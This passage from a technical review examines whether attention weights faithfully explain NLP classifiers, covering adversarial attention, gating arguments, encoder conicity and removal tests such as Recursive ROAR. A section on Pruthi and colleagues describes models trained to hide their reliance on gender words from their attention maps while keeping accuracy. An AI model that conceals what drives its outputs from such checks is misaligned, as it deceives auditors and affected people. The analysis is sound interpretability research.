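Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that these results should worry anyone who hopes to find one true interpretation in the weights, but they think the per-text search greatly exaggerated the problem. In one film review, the search moved all the weight to a single token, while the adversary gave several tokens more than 0.1 each. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, say the experiment shows that attention cannot change significantly without affecting performance,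 but the F1 scores in the table contradict this.

The adversary shows that the original model's attention map is wrong only if two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as an unstated assumption behind such tests, and they do not endorse it. It is doubtful here because the adversary has its own encoder, which may store the verdict at different positions. Each map could then be accurate for its own model. Jain and Wallace avoided this difficulty by keeping the model fixed, but they used weights that the model might never produce. Neither experiment has a single model that produces both patterns for the same text.

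### Borrowed weights as guides for a simpler network

The remaining test is whether attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the LSTM with a network that transforms each word without access to its neighbours. During both training and testing, this network had to combine the words using fixed weights from another source. The table gives its F1 scores.

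| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-level network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights worked better than those the word-level network learned for itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that trained attention captures something about which words matter, and that the adversaries' weights are not equally good explanations.

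The diabetes result overstates the contrast because that adversary had already lost accuracy in its own model, with an F1 of 0.690. The comparison is cleaner on the two film-review tasks, where the adversaries scored 0.815 and 0.905 in their own models but their weights were still worse guides than equal weights.

On anaemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few highly indicative words make it hard to move the weights away from good ones on this task, where positive cases also outnumber negative ones. They add that this adversary's weights diverged less from the originals, by about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 elsewhere. That difference is small to explain such a large gap in F1.

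One limit on what the test can prove is that the LSTM processes the whole text before it assigns the weights, so the weights can convey part of its prediction. For example, if the LSTM has already classified a review as positive, it may put its weight on "brilliant" and almost none on "dull". The word-level network will then get the answer right mostly because of the weights.

The test also applies the weights to the words at each position, although the LSTM applied them to encoded vectors. An adversary may put nearly all its weight on "by" because its encoder has stored the prediction in that position's vector. The word-level network would then receive almost nothing but the word "by" and fail. Its failure would show that the adversary's weights are a poor guide to which words are informative, but not that they misrepresent how the adversary works.

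### Models trained to hide what they use

Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary could move its attention anywhere. A dishonest developer would more likely want to keep attention away from particular words, such as those that reveal a person's gender. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to do this by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

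R = −λ log(1 − w)

Here w is the total attention weight on the forbidden words. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69λ when w is 0.5 and about 0.01λ when w is 0.01.

The experiment works only if the model needs the forbidden words. In one task, models had to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed 90% of the female surgeons and male physicians, which made gender a useful clue. A recurrent model reached 96.4% accuracy with the gender words and 93.3% without them. The penalty cut its attention to those words from 50.3% to 0.08%, and its accuracy stayed at 96.4%.

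A second task gives stronger evidence because it required the pronouns. The label was the subject's gender, which Pruthi and colleagues assigned from the pronouns alone. Accuracy was 100% with the pronouns and 63.3% without them. After training with the penalty, the model gave the pronouns less than a millionth of a percent of its attention and still scored 100%.

Pruthi and colleagues also tested BERT, on film reviews to which they had added an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. The whole review was forbidden, and without it BERT's accuracy was near chance (50.4%). They blocked attention between the review and the added sentence, so that only the marker BERT uses for classification could attend to both. The largest share of attention that any head gave the review fell from 96.2% to under 0.001%, while accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 90.2%. The smaller models did not maintain their accuracy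 on this task, and the recurrent one dropped from 76.9% to about 61%.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways that models compensated. The recurrent model moved information from the pronouns to neighbouring words before the attention layer. It still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly when its attention weights on the pronouns were set to exactly zero. A simpler model, which attended directly to separate word vectors, fell to about 50% under the same test. It had lengthened the pronouns' vectors to make up for their small weights. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector might have revealed the simpler model's reliance on the pronouns, but it would not have revealed the recurrent model's.

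Three graduate students then looked at attention maps for 50 predictions from each of three recurrent models that classified the physicians and surgeons. All three models had about 96% accuracy and relied on gender. The students thought that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions, but none of the predictions from the model trained with the penalty. They also rated how well the maps captured what drove the predictions, giving the ordinary model 3.00 out of 4 and the penalty model 2.67. The third model, trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's KL term, scored only 1.00 because it usually put all its attention on one uninformative word. Three people is a very small sample, though their answers agreed almost perfectly.

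Madsen and colleagues reply that such experiments aren't evidence about faithfulness, because a model whose training objective was changed to make it deceive is no longer the standard model people wanted to understand. This is a good reply for an honest developer examining an ordinary model, since ordinary training doesn't push attention away from the words the model uses. But ordinary training rewards correct outputs, not attention to those words, and the negative diabetes records show that the attention patterns it produces can vary widely even without an adversary.

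The reply does not help an auditor, who may not know how the developer trained the model. Pruthi and colleagues have shown that a model can rely on gender even when its attention map appears to show that it doesn't, so a company's attention map would not prove that its hiring model ignores gender.

### Which claims the evidence reaches

The alternative patterns show that an attention map is not the only explanation of an output, but they have less bearing on whether the network used information from the highlighted tokens. Pruthi and colleagues refute a different inference, that a small weight on a token means the network did not use it.

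The first objection weakens Jain and Wallace's experiments less than Wiegreffe and Pinter allow, at least as tests of whether attention caused the output. An intervention can be informative even if the model would never make the same change on its own. When Jain and Wallace changed the weights and the prediction stayed the same, the choice between those two attention patterns made no difference to the prediction, given the encoded vectors. Grimsley (2020) goes further and asserts that attention layers over text cannot provide causal explanations at all. The positive diabetes cases are evidence against that general claim, because changing the weights there did change the output.

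None of the pattern-swapping experiments edited the text, so they cannot show whether changing the highlighted words would change the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter's word-level network gives indirect evidence that it would, since it shows that ordinary attention tends to fall on informative words.

Recent papers still use the exclusivity argument. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, cites it against attention maps alongside Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) goes too far in concluding that several attention patterns can implement the same computation, because the experiments showed only that they can give the same output. Its practical advice to change the heads and measure the effect is sounder, since looking at maps cannot show which patterns matter.

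### The same questions in transformers

In a later reply to the original dispute about small classifiers, Naim and Asher argue that attention patterns that look different may share the same effective part, meaning the part that affects the output. If α is the vector of attention weights and the rows of a matrix T are the tokens' vectors, the attention layer's output is αT. With enough tokens, one can add a change δ to the weights such that δT = 0 and the entries of δ sum to 0, which leaves the output exactly the same. Naim and Asher remove this ineffective part by projection and call what remains efficient attention. They reran Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary on small classifiers for four text-classification tasks and report that the original and adversarial weights had nearly the same efficient form.

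The algebra does not guarantee that result, because it covers only patterns that give the same layer output. Two patterns can give the same prediction from different layer outputs, and an adversary also has different vectors. Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient weights are never negative, but they can be. For example, if three tokens have the one-dimensional vectors 0, 1 and 3 and the weights 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, the projection gives them efficient weights of about 0.677, 0.419 and −0.096.

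Their analysis does show that a transformer head has an alternative pattern with exactly the same output whenever it combines at least two more tokens than there are numbers in its value vectors. In the smallest GPT-2, where these vectors have 64 numbers, 66 tokens are enough. Finding more alternative patterns for a long text would therefore reveal little. It is more useful to ask how much a transformer depends on weights that vary with the text.

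Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, while looking for a way to make training more efficient. Halfway through training a language model with 144 heads, they replaced the attention weights in a quarter of the heads with fixed averages over sample texts, then finished training. Perplexity, which rises as next-token prediction gets worse, increased by only 0.77%. Fixing half the heads increased it by 2.49%. They had picked the heads whose patterns varied least between texts. When they fixed a quarter of the heads at random instead, the increase in perplexity nearly doubled.

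A head with fixed attention weights has the same attention map for every text of a given length, so the map cannot explain why two texts of that length got different outputs. The head's value vectors still vary with the text and may explain the difference.

The effect depended heavily on when the heads were fixed. Fixing a quarter of them after training, when the model could no longer adapt, raised perplexity by 8.2%. The uniform baseline doesn't show this difference, since a model that can learn to do without variable attention may still rely on it if it trained with it. Fixing a smaller share of heads did less harm in Qwen3-4B, a larger model. Average accuracy on five tasks fell by 0.37 percentage points when 10% of its heads were fixed without further training.

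Dong (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained a transformer but left its query and key matrices at their random starting values. The model was still competitive at language modelling. Its attention weights still depended on the text, because the random matrices acted on vectors that the other layers had learned to produce. Good attention patterns therefore do not require trained queries and keys, which complicates the objection that attention weights get their meaning from the trained parts that compute them.

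In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) ran a test much like the one with the word-level network. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat them as tokens. The researchers imposed the attention maps of a pre-trained vision transformer on a new one, which had to learn everything else from scratch. The new model classified 85.1% of images in the ImageNet benchmark correctly. An identical model without those maps scored 83.0%, and the pre-trained model scored 85.7% after further training on the task. As with the recurrent classifiers, the attention weights contained information that another network could use.

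That success depended on the receiving network. In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 pre-trained models from 11 families. Transferred attention helped with seven families, but with the other four it did worse than no transfer, by up to 5.1 percentage points. They traced the failures to differences in architecture. When they added untrained versions of the components that the new model lacked, transfer succeeded for all four families. When attention from one network fails to guide another, the cause may therefore be a mismatch between the two. This is another reason for caution about the adversaries' poor scores in the word-level network. Qin and colleagues also found that how accurately a pre-trained model's attention maps located objects in images did not predict which transfers would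 fail.

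## Why does the answer change with the task and the encoder?

Most of the classifiers in the 2019 dispute read a single text. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth and colleagues objected that attention matters least in such models, so results from them may not carry over to translation or to tasks that compare two texts. They tested recurrent models on all three kinds of task. For each task, they trained a uniform baseline, and they also equalized or shuffled the attention weights in the ordinary trained model. The table gives some of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, or for translation in BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100.

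| Task | Input | Ordinary score | Trained with equal weights | Equal weights after training | Shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | one text | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp reviews | one text | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | two sentences | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN news questions | passage and question | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI stories, one fact | story and question | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
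| Multi30k translation | source sentence | 31.3 BLEU | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

In SNLI, the model must decide whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Training with equal weights lowered the score by 41.8 points on SNLI and by 0.8 on IMDB, though the single-text models lost more when they could not adapt to equal weights through training. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention weights explain predictions on paired texts and in translation, but not in single-text classification.

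### Attention over one text as a gate

To explain the difference, they argue that attention over a single text is only a gate. A gating unit multiplies a vector by a number computed from the same input, which lets more or less of the vector through:

output = f(x) × σ(g(x))

In a single-text classifier, the attention score at each position depends only on the encoded vector there:

eᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W hᵢ + b)

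A gate multiplies f(x) by σ(g(x)), where x is the vector for a word. Attention has this form if f leaves x unchanged, g is the attention score, and the softmax replaces σ. Vashishth and colleagues argue that this is why Jain and Wallace could shuffle the weights with so little effect. Attention can't be rewritten as a gate when the score also depends on a second text, or on the state of a network that is partway through a translation.

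The conclusion doesn't follow from the algebra, even though the algebra is nearly right. (With a softmax, raising the weight on one position lowers the weight on others, which isn't true of an ordinary gate.) A gate that blocks every vector except the one for "dull" determines what the classifier receives, and its settings show which vector that was. Shuffling the weights also changed the output for patients whom the model had classified as diabetic, even though the diabetes records are single texts too. And for any given question, the weights over a passage depend only on the passage, so attention in a question-answering model is also a gate, with settings that change from question to question.

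Vashishth and colleagues expected transformers to behave differently, because each token's attention weights in a transformer also depend on another token. They shuffled the weights in more and more layers of BERT and of a transformer trained to translate. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including tasks on single texts. Translation performance fell most when shuffling nearly cut off the decoder, which writes the translation, from the source sentence.

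However, a shuffle destroys both the part of an attention pattern that varies with the text and the part that stays the same. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, removed only the part that varies. They replaced the weights in each head with that head's average over many texts, then trained a new classifier on top of the otherwise unchanged model. Fixing all 144 heads of RoBERTa-base (a close relative of BERT) this way lowered accuracy on film-review sentences only from 0.91 to 0.87. In about 90% of the averaged patterns, tokens attended mostly to themselves or their neighbours. Shuffling scrambles that arrangement too, so the damage it did to BERT is weak evidence that the model needed weights tailored to each text.

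### The manual evaluation

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people to judge attention maps for IMDB reviews and bAbI stories. For each task, they mixed 100 samples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights. Annotators decided whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant to the model's prediction. They agreed closely with one another (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.84 and 0.82).

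| | IMDB, original | IMDB, shuffled | bAbI, original | bAbI, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top words judged relevant | 84% | 12% | 98.5% | 22% |
| Prediction correct | 91% | 84% | 98% | 24% |

Annotators usually found the original attention maps sensible on both tasks. Altering the maps so that they no longer made sense hardly affected the IMDB predictions but made the bAbI predictions far less accurate. Vashishth and colleagues take this as evidence that attention reflects the model's reasoning only on paired texts. But the annotators were judging plausibility, and the fall in accuracy shows that the bAbI model depended on its attention weights. Neither result establishes that the highlighted words were the model's reasons.

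One of their IMDB examples praises a film but regrets that it isn't available on video. The model gave its highest weights to "great", "too" and "bad". They see this as typical of a gate, because some of these words suggest a positive review and others a negative one. But we would equally expect this pattern if high weights marked influential words, whichever way those words pushed the prediction.

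### What equal weights hide

The collapse on paired texts has a simpler explanation than gating. In the SNLI models, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of the premise's vectors, so the hypothesis can affect the prediction only by changing the weights. When the weights are equal, the hypothesis has no effect, and the model has to predict how the two sentences are related from the premise alone. Its accuracy falls to 33.9%, which is chance for three classes. A second version of the model, in which the hypothesis encoder starts from the final state of the premise encoder, also falls to 33.9%, from 78.1%.

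In question answering, a model with equal attention weights reads the passage without using the question. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, had tested this situation by pairing passages with random questions. Their models still answered 53% of the one-fact bAbI questions and 38.3% of the CNN questions correctly. The equal-weight models of Vashishth and colleagues scored about the same, 51.7% and 32.6%. The scores differ more for stories that require two or three facts. Kaushik and Lipton's model, which had a different architecture, reached 86% and 60% on these, while the equal-weight models reached 48.4% and 44.4%.

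Even the size of the SNLI drop depends on which sentence the model attends over. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses to fit each label and left clues in their wording. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that a simple classifier could recover many of the labels without seeing the premise. A more recent model in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gets 57.7% of the labels right from the hypothesis alone. If Vashishth and colleagues had placed attention over the hypothesis, equal weights might have lowered accuracy by closer to 20 points than 42.

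Attention weights can matter much less when the classifier has another source of information. In *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015) gave the final classifier a vector for the hypothesis as well as the weighted sum over the premise. Their model scored 80.9% on SNLI without attention and 82.3% with it. They cautioned against reading too much into the weights, because the model could bypass what attention retrieved. Both texts also remained available to the model in the RoBERTa experiment, where fixing the weights in every attention head lowered accuracy from 78% to 69% on MultiNLI, a broader version of the SNLI task. Equal weights had lowered the recurrent model's accuracy on the same task from 61.1% to 34.5%.

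### Needed weights and informative weights

A model's accuracy can depend on its attention weights even if the largest ones fall on irrelevant words. In the second version of the SNLI model, the hypothesis encoder has already received a summary of the premise, so it could in principle compute the verdict by itself. It could then use attention as a code, putting all the weight on the first word of the premise for "implies" and on the last word for "contradicts", and the classifier would learn to tell the verdict from the vector it received. Replacing these weights with equal ones would reduce accuracy to chance, even though the original heat map highlighted a word that had nothing to do with the verdict. Nobody has shown that the SNLI models work like this, but a fall in accuracy can't rule it out.

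Other measures do not show that attention explains models better on paired texts. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, correlated attention weights with gradients in ordinary LSTM models, using Pearson's correlation, which depends less than Kendall's tau on how the many unimportant words rank. The correlation averaged 0.64 over their eight single-text datasets and 0.41 over their six paired-text ones. It was only 0.16 for bAbI stories that need two facts, a task on which Vashishth and colleagues found attention essential. Gradients are not a definitive measure of importance, but this pattern is the opposite of what the gating argument predicts.

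Similar caution applies to translation, although the task clearly needs attention and is where researchers first read attention maps as explanations. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point to evidence that attribution methods match source words with their translations better than attention does. They add that such methods usually follow the whole computation from input words to output, whereas an attention weight describes a single step. They see no reason to prefer attention when a developer wants to know which words mattered.

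### Separating the task from the architecture

The survey *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) presents the findings of Vashishth and colleagues as a difference between tasks. But the single-text and paired-text models also had different architectures. The single-text classifier received information from the whole input whatever the attention weights were, while half the input could reach the paired-text classifier only through those weights. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the task or the architecture was responsible.

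To separate the effect of the task from that of the architecture, researchers would have to run several tasks through several architectures. They could run SNLI through four models: one that uses the hypothesis only to set the attention weights, one that also passes it straight to the classifier, one that attends over the hypothesis instead of the premise, and one that joins both sentences into one text. They could run film reviews through the same four models by pairing each review with a question about one aspect of the film. If equal weights caused large drops in accuracy in the same architecture on every task, the architecture would be the cause. Researchers would also need to compare each equal-weight model with one that never receives the second text, to show how much of the drop comes from the missing text. Accuracy can only show whether the weights are needed, so every combination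 would also need erasure tests.

Work on images has begun to use such designs. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests every combination of two image encoders, two text decoders and two tasks. The decoder largely determined how far attention shifted between tasks. The similarity between a model's maps for the two tasks was about 0.75 with a recurrent decoder and about 0.35 with a transformer decoder, whichever encoder was used. These figures describe where the models attended, not whether the maps were faithful. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) keeps one task and varies the architecture. One of its four models is a transformer that preserves the spatial layout of the image much as a convolutional network does, which helps separate the effect of attention from the effect of layout.

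For sequences, Dong instead kept the basic design the same and changed the task. In one version of the transformer, Dong replaced the attention weights with fixed random numbers that did not depend on the text, and trained everything else.

| Task | Ordinary transformer | Fixed random mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55% | 92.56% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% |
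| Looking up a value in a list of pairs | 100% | 11.24% |

These results show that the task matters when the architecture is the same. But they do not match the division between single and paired inputs, because addition has two inputs and did not need variable weights. In the addition task, the digits to combine are always in the same places. In the lookup task, the model reads up to 30 pairs of symbols followed by the first symbol of one pair, and must produce its partner. The right position depends on the content of the list, so fixed weights cannot pick it out.

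### Encoders whose vectors look alike

The encoder is a separate cause. It can make the weights irrelevant by giving every position nearly the same vector, as the LSTM may have done with the "waste" review. For a two-way classifier with scores sᵢ, moving from weights α to weights β changes the average score by at most

½ (|α₁ − β₁| + … + |αₙ − βₙ|) × (largest s − smallest s)

The first factor can't exceed 1. If all the scores lie within 0.1 of one another, rearranging the weights can't move the average by more than 0.1.

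Mohankumar and colleagues measured how alike the vectors were with a quantity called conicity, the average cosine of the angle between each vector and the mean of them all:

conicity = (1/n) × [cos(h₁, h̄) + … + cos(hₙ, h̄)]

The similarity measure is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. In ordinary LSTM models it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions.

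They then built two encoders that keep the vectors apart. The orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new vector the part that points in the same direction as the sum of the earlier ones. The diversity LSTM is an ordinary LSTM with a penalty proportional to conicity added to its training loss. The table compares the diversity LSTM with the ordinary one and with a network that processes each word separately.

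| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: diversity | Accuracy: word-level | Conicity: ordinary → diversity | Correlation with gradients: ordinary → diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 89.5% | 88.5% | 88.3% | 0.69 → 0.08 | 0.80 → 0.89 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6% | 95.4% | 92.9% | 0.53 → 0.06 | 0.55 → 0.79 |
| SNLI | 78.2% | 77.0% | 75.4% | 0.56 → 0.12 | 0.58 → 0.51 |
| Paraphrased questions | 78.7% | 78.4% | 77.8% | 0.59 → 0.04 | 0.19 → 0.58 |
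| bAbI stories, two facts | 40.1% | 40.2% | 33.2% | 0.48 → 0.05 | 0.16 → 0.70 |
| CNN news questions | 63.1% | 58.2% | 37.4% | 0.45 → 0.06 | 0.58 → 0.75 |

When Mohankumar and colleagues repeated the shuffling test, the outputs of both new models changed much more than those of the ordinary LSTM. The researchers also erased vectors in order of attention weight, starting with the highest. On several datasets, the new models changed their decisions much sooner than the ordinary LSTM, which kept its decision until a large fraction of the vectors had been erased. Question answering was an exception, because the ordinary LSTM already attended to the answer words and changed its answer soon after they were erased. In paraphrase detection, decisions were slow to change with any encoder, perhaps because the evidence is spread over the whole question.

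The shuffling result is close to guaranteed, since vectors trained to differ will give different sums when the weights are shuffled. The erasure result is more informative, because vectors could differ greatly without attention giving the most weight to the decisive ones. Together, the erasure result and the gradient correlations are good evidence that similar vectors were part of the reason attention explained recurrent classifiers poorly.

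However, part of the improvement may have come from making the encoder use less context. On IMDB, the diversity LSTM was barely more accurate than the word-level network, and attention had agreed well with gradients in the averaging models of 2019 largely because of the models' arithmetic. Reduced context can't explain all of the improvement, because on CNN questions the diversity LSTM still beat the word-level network by more than 20 points, and the correlation between its attention and gradients still rose.

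On SNLI, by contrast, the correlation between attention and gradients fell. Yet people who compared heat maps for 200 SNLI examples preferred those of the diversity LSTM in 62% of cases, so a map can become more plausible while agreeing less with another measure of importance. On Yelp, they preferred the diversity LSTM's maps in 72% of cases, and the share of attention on punctuation had dropped from 28.6% to 3.1%.

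Conicity is also an imperfect guide to whether the weights matter. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a conicity of 0.95, but a classifier that uses only the second number gives them opposite scores, so its output depends entirely on the weights. Conicity cannot explain the contrast between single and paired texts either. It was 0.56 on SNLI and 0.53 on Yelp, but in the models of Vashishth and colleagues, shuffling the weights lowered the score by 41 points on SNLI and about 8 on Yelp. How the second text reaches the classifier explains that gap better.

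Keeping vectors apart doesn't ensure that each one represents its own word. The vector for "film" could differ from all the others and still mostly contain information about "dull". *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) adds a training objective that ties each vector to the word at its position. Altering the attention weights changed predictions more in models trained this way. The paper recommends such training to anyone who wants to interpret attention, but warns that it is far from foolproof. Neither remedy helps explain a model already in use, because both require training a new one.

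### Nine combinations of encoder and attention

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) combined three encoders with three kinds of attention. The encoders were a bidirectional LSTM, a convolutional network and a word-level network. The kinds of attention were additive, dot-product and "deep", which computes the scores with several layers.

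They asked whether higher weights go to vectors with more information about the output. They took the vector with the highest weight from every test text, pooled these vectors and estimated their mutual information with the model's output, which is how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the output. They repeated this for the second-highest weight and each lower rank. They then compared the ranking by weight with the ranking by mutual information, using a version of Kendall's tau that counts errors near the top more heavily. Tau averaged 0.80 for additive attention, 0.74 for deep attention and 0.45 for dot-product attention. It was highest for the LSTM with additive attention, at 0.92. It was lower on question answering and SNLI than on single texts, which again conflicts with Vashishth and colleagues.

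The LSTM's high score does not necessarily contradict the 2019 tests in which attention over recurrent encoders agreed poorly with gradients. Those tests measured the importance of words, while this one, like Serrano and Smith's, measures the importance of encoded vectors. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not extend to the input words.

Their measure also pools all the test texts before comparing the rankings. A tau of 0.92 means that vectors with the highest weights tend to be the most informative across a dataset, but it does not show how often the map for a particular text is wrong.

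When Wen and colleagues froze a trained encoder and trained a new additive attention layer on top, tau stayed the same or rose slightly. When they froze the attention weights and retrained the encoder, tau dropped on every dataset, by as much as 1.70 on bAbI. So the attention layer finds the informative vectors, but the encoder does not reliably move information to the positions with high weights. Wen and colleagues also trained adversaries using Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, and tau fell by only 0.02 to 0.09 even though the attention patterns had changed substantially. This supports the idea that two models can make the same predictions with different attention maps, each suited to its own encoder.

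Wen and colleagues found that the order of the weights was least reliable when they were nearly equal. Replacing the softmax with a version that tends to produce more uneven weights kept tau the same or raised it in 85 of 99 models. But Bibal and colleagues describe research in which training attention to be sparse, with most of the weight on a few positions, generally reduced its agreement with other explanation methods.

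## How can inputs be removed without distorting the test?

The most direct way to check an attention map is to remove the words it highlights and see whether the output changes. This test doesn't assume that gradients or any other measure of importance is correct. But a text with half its words missing is unlike the text the model was trained on, and the output may change for that reason alone. Researchers have tried several ways to separate this effect from the effect of losing important words, and attention appears to explain the output better under some of them than under others.

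### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces the two standard scores to DeYoung and colleagues, who codified them in 2020. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen class when it reads the full text x. For the top k words in a ranking:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without the top k words)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(the top k words alone)

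A good ranking has a high comprehensiveness score, because removing its top words should weaken the model's prediction. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes that its sufficiency score should be low, because those words alone should nearly preserve the prediction.

Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for a review that calls a film both dull and tedious. Two rankings of the review's words might score as follows with k = 2.

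| Top two words | p without them | p with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull", "tedious" | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| "dull", "film" | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The second ranking does almost as well on sufficiency but much worse on comprehensiveness, because it misses "tedious".

Researchers define comprehensiveness and sufficiency differently, so their scores are hard to compare. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses changes in the model's decision instead of changes in probability, and averages over many values of k. Its comprehensiveness score is the share of removals that change the decision, and its sufficiency score is the share of reduced texts that preserve it, so higher is better for both. This method misses a drop in probability from 0.90 to 0.55 because the decision stays the same, yet such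 a drop may be the only effect of removing the inputs that a good ranking puts first when the model is confident.

### Texts unlike any in the training data

If a sentiment classifier leans towards "positive" whenever half the words are missing, every ranking, even a random one, will get a high comprehensiveness score on negative reviews. Sufficiency is more prone to this problem, since keeping five words of a 180-word review means removing 175.

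This problem occurs in ordinary transformers. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa in the usual way and then replaced every token in the test texts with a mask, a special token that stands for a missing word. Only the length of each text was left, so a model that handled masks properly should do about as well as always guessing the most common class, but the fine-tuned models did worse. The first round of training for models like RoBERTa does include masks, but they typically replace only 12% or 15% of the tokens, and the models may lose the ability to handle masks during fine-tuning.

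*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares each ranking with random removals of the same size. This is only a partial remedy, because it controls for how many words are missing but not for which ones. If attention is highest on punctuation and sentence markers, for instance, removing the top-ranked words may garble a text more than removing the same number at random, and the ranking will score higher because the garbled text confuses the model.

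*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that removal tests are unreliable for large language models, which raise two further difficulties. Unnatural text can trigger unrelated behaviour, such as a refusal to answer. A model may also answer from what it learned in training instead of from the text it is given. If a passage names Canberra as the capital of Australia and we mask "Canberra", the model will probably still get the answer right. In a removal test, that would count against any explanation that highlighted the word, even though the model may have read the answer from the passage and relied on its training only once the word was masked. The unchanged answer shows that the output doesn't depend on the word, but it doesn't show that the model never used it.

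### Removing and retraining

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy for image classifiers, remove-and-retrain (ROAR). They ranked the pixels in every image by estimated importance, replaced the top-ranked ones with grey and trained a new model on the altered images. Such images should no longer be unfamiliar to a model trained on them. If the new model does worse than one trained on images with the same share of pixels removed at random, the top-ranked pixels must have held useful information.

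A correct ranking can still fail ROAR. Suppose every negative review in a dataset calls its film both dull and tedious, and a ranking correctly reports that the original model relied on "dull". After we mask "dull" everywhere, a new model trained on the masked reviews can rely on "tedious" and do just as well. A failure may therefore mean that the ranking is bad or that the data contain duplicate clues, and Hooker and colleagues treated such results as inconclusive.

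Madsen and colleagues fixed this with Recursive ROAR, which recomputes the ranking after every removal:

1. Train a model and rank the words in each text.
2. Mask the top 10% of words.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts.
4. Use the new model to rank the words that remain, then mask another 10%.
5. Repeat until every word is masked.

In the example, the second model relies on "tedious", so a faithful ranking will put that word first and the next step will remove it. Madsen and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the same signal, and ranked the features by their weights in a linear model. Recursive ROAR gave the same result as the ideal order, which removes the four informative features first, but plain ROAR did not. On the real diabetes records, which repeat much of their information, gradient importance beat random removal only under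 Recursive ROAR.

Masking 10% at a time is a compromise, because masking single words would require far too many models. The size of the step matters most for long texts. In one check on the diabetes records, RoBERTa scored 65% after a single step masked about 51 tokens chosen by integrated gradients (a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one). When the researchers instead masked one token at a time and recomputed the ranking each time, masking just ten tokens lowered the score to 55%. Their broad conclusions stayed the same, but a large step can evidently hide much of the information in a ranking.

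### The area between two curves

Recursive ROAR produces a curve of performance against the share of words masked. To turn it into one number, Madsen and colleagues take the area between this curve and the curve for random masking. They then divide by the area between the random curve and a flat line at the performance of a model that sees only masks. They call the result the relative area between curves, or RACU. With equal steps numbered from 0 to n,

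RACU = [½d₀ + d₁ + … + dₙ₋₁ + ½dₙ] / [½g₀ + g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁ + ½gₙ]

Here dᵢ is the random curve minus the ranking's curve at step i, and gᵢ is the random curve minus its own final value. A score of zero means the ranking is no better than chance, and a negative score means it is worse.

Here is an invented example with steps of 25%.

| Share of words masked | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
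| Accuracy, random masking | 90 | 84 | 76 | 66 | 50 |
| Accuracy, masking by attention | 90 | 70 | 60 | 54 | 50 |
| Difference, d | 0 | 14 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Room to fall, g | 40 | 34 | 26 | 16 | 0 |

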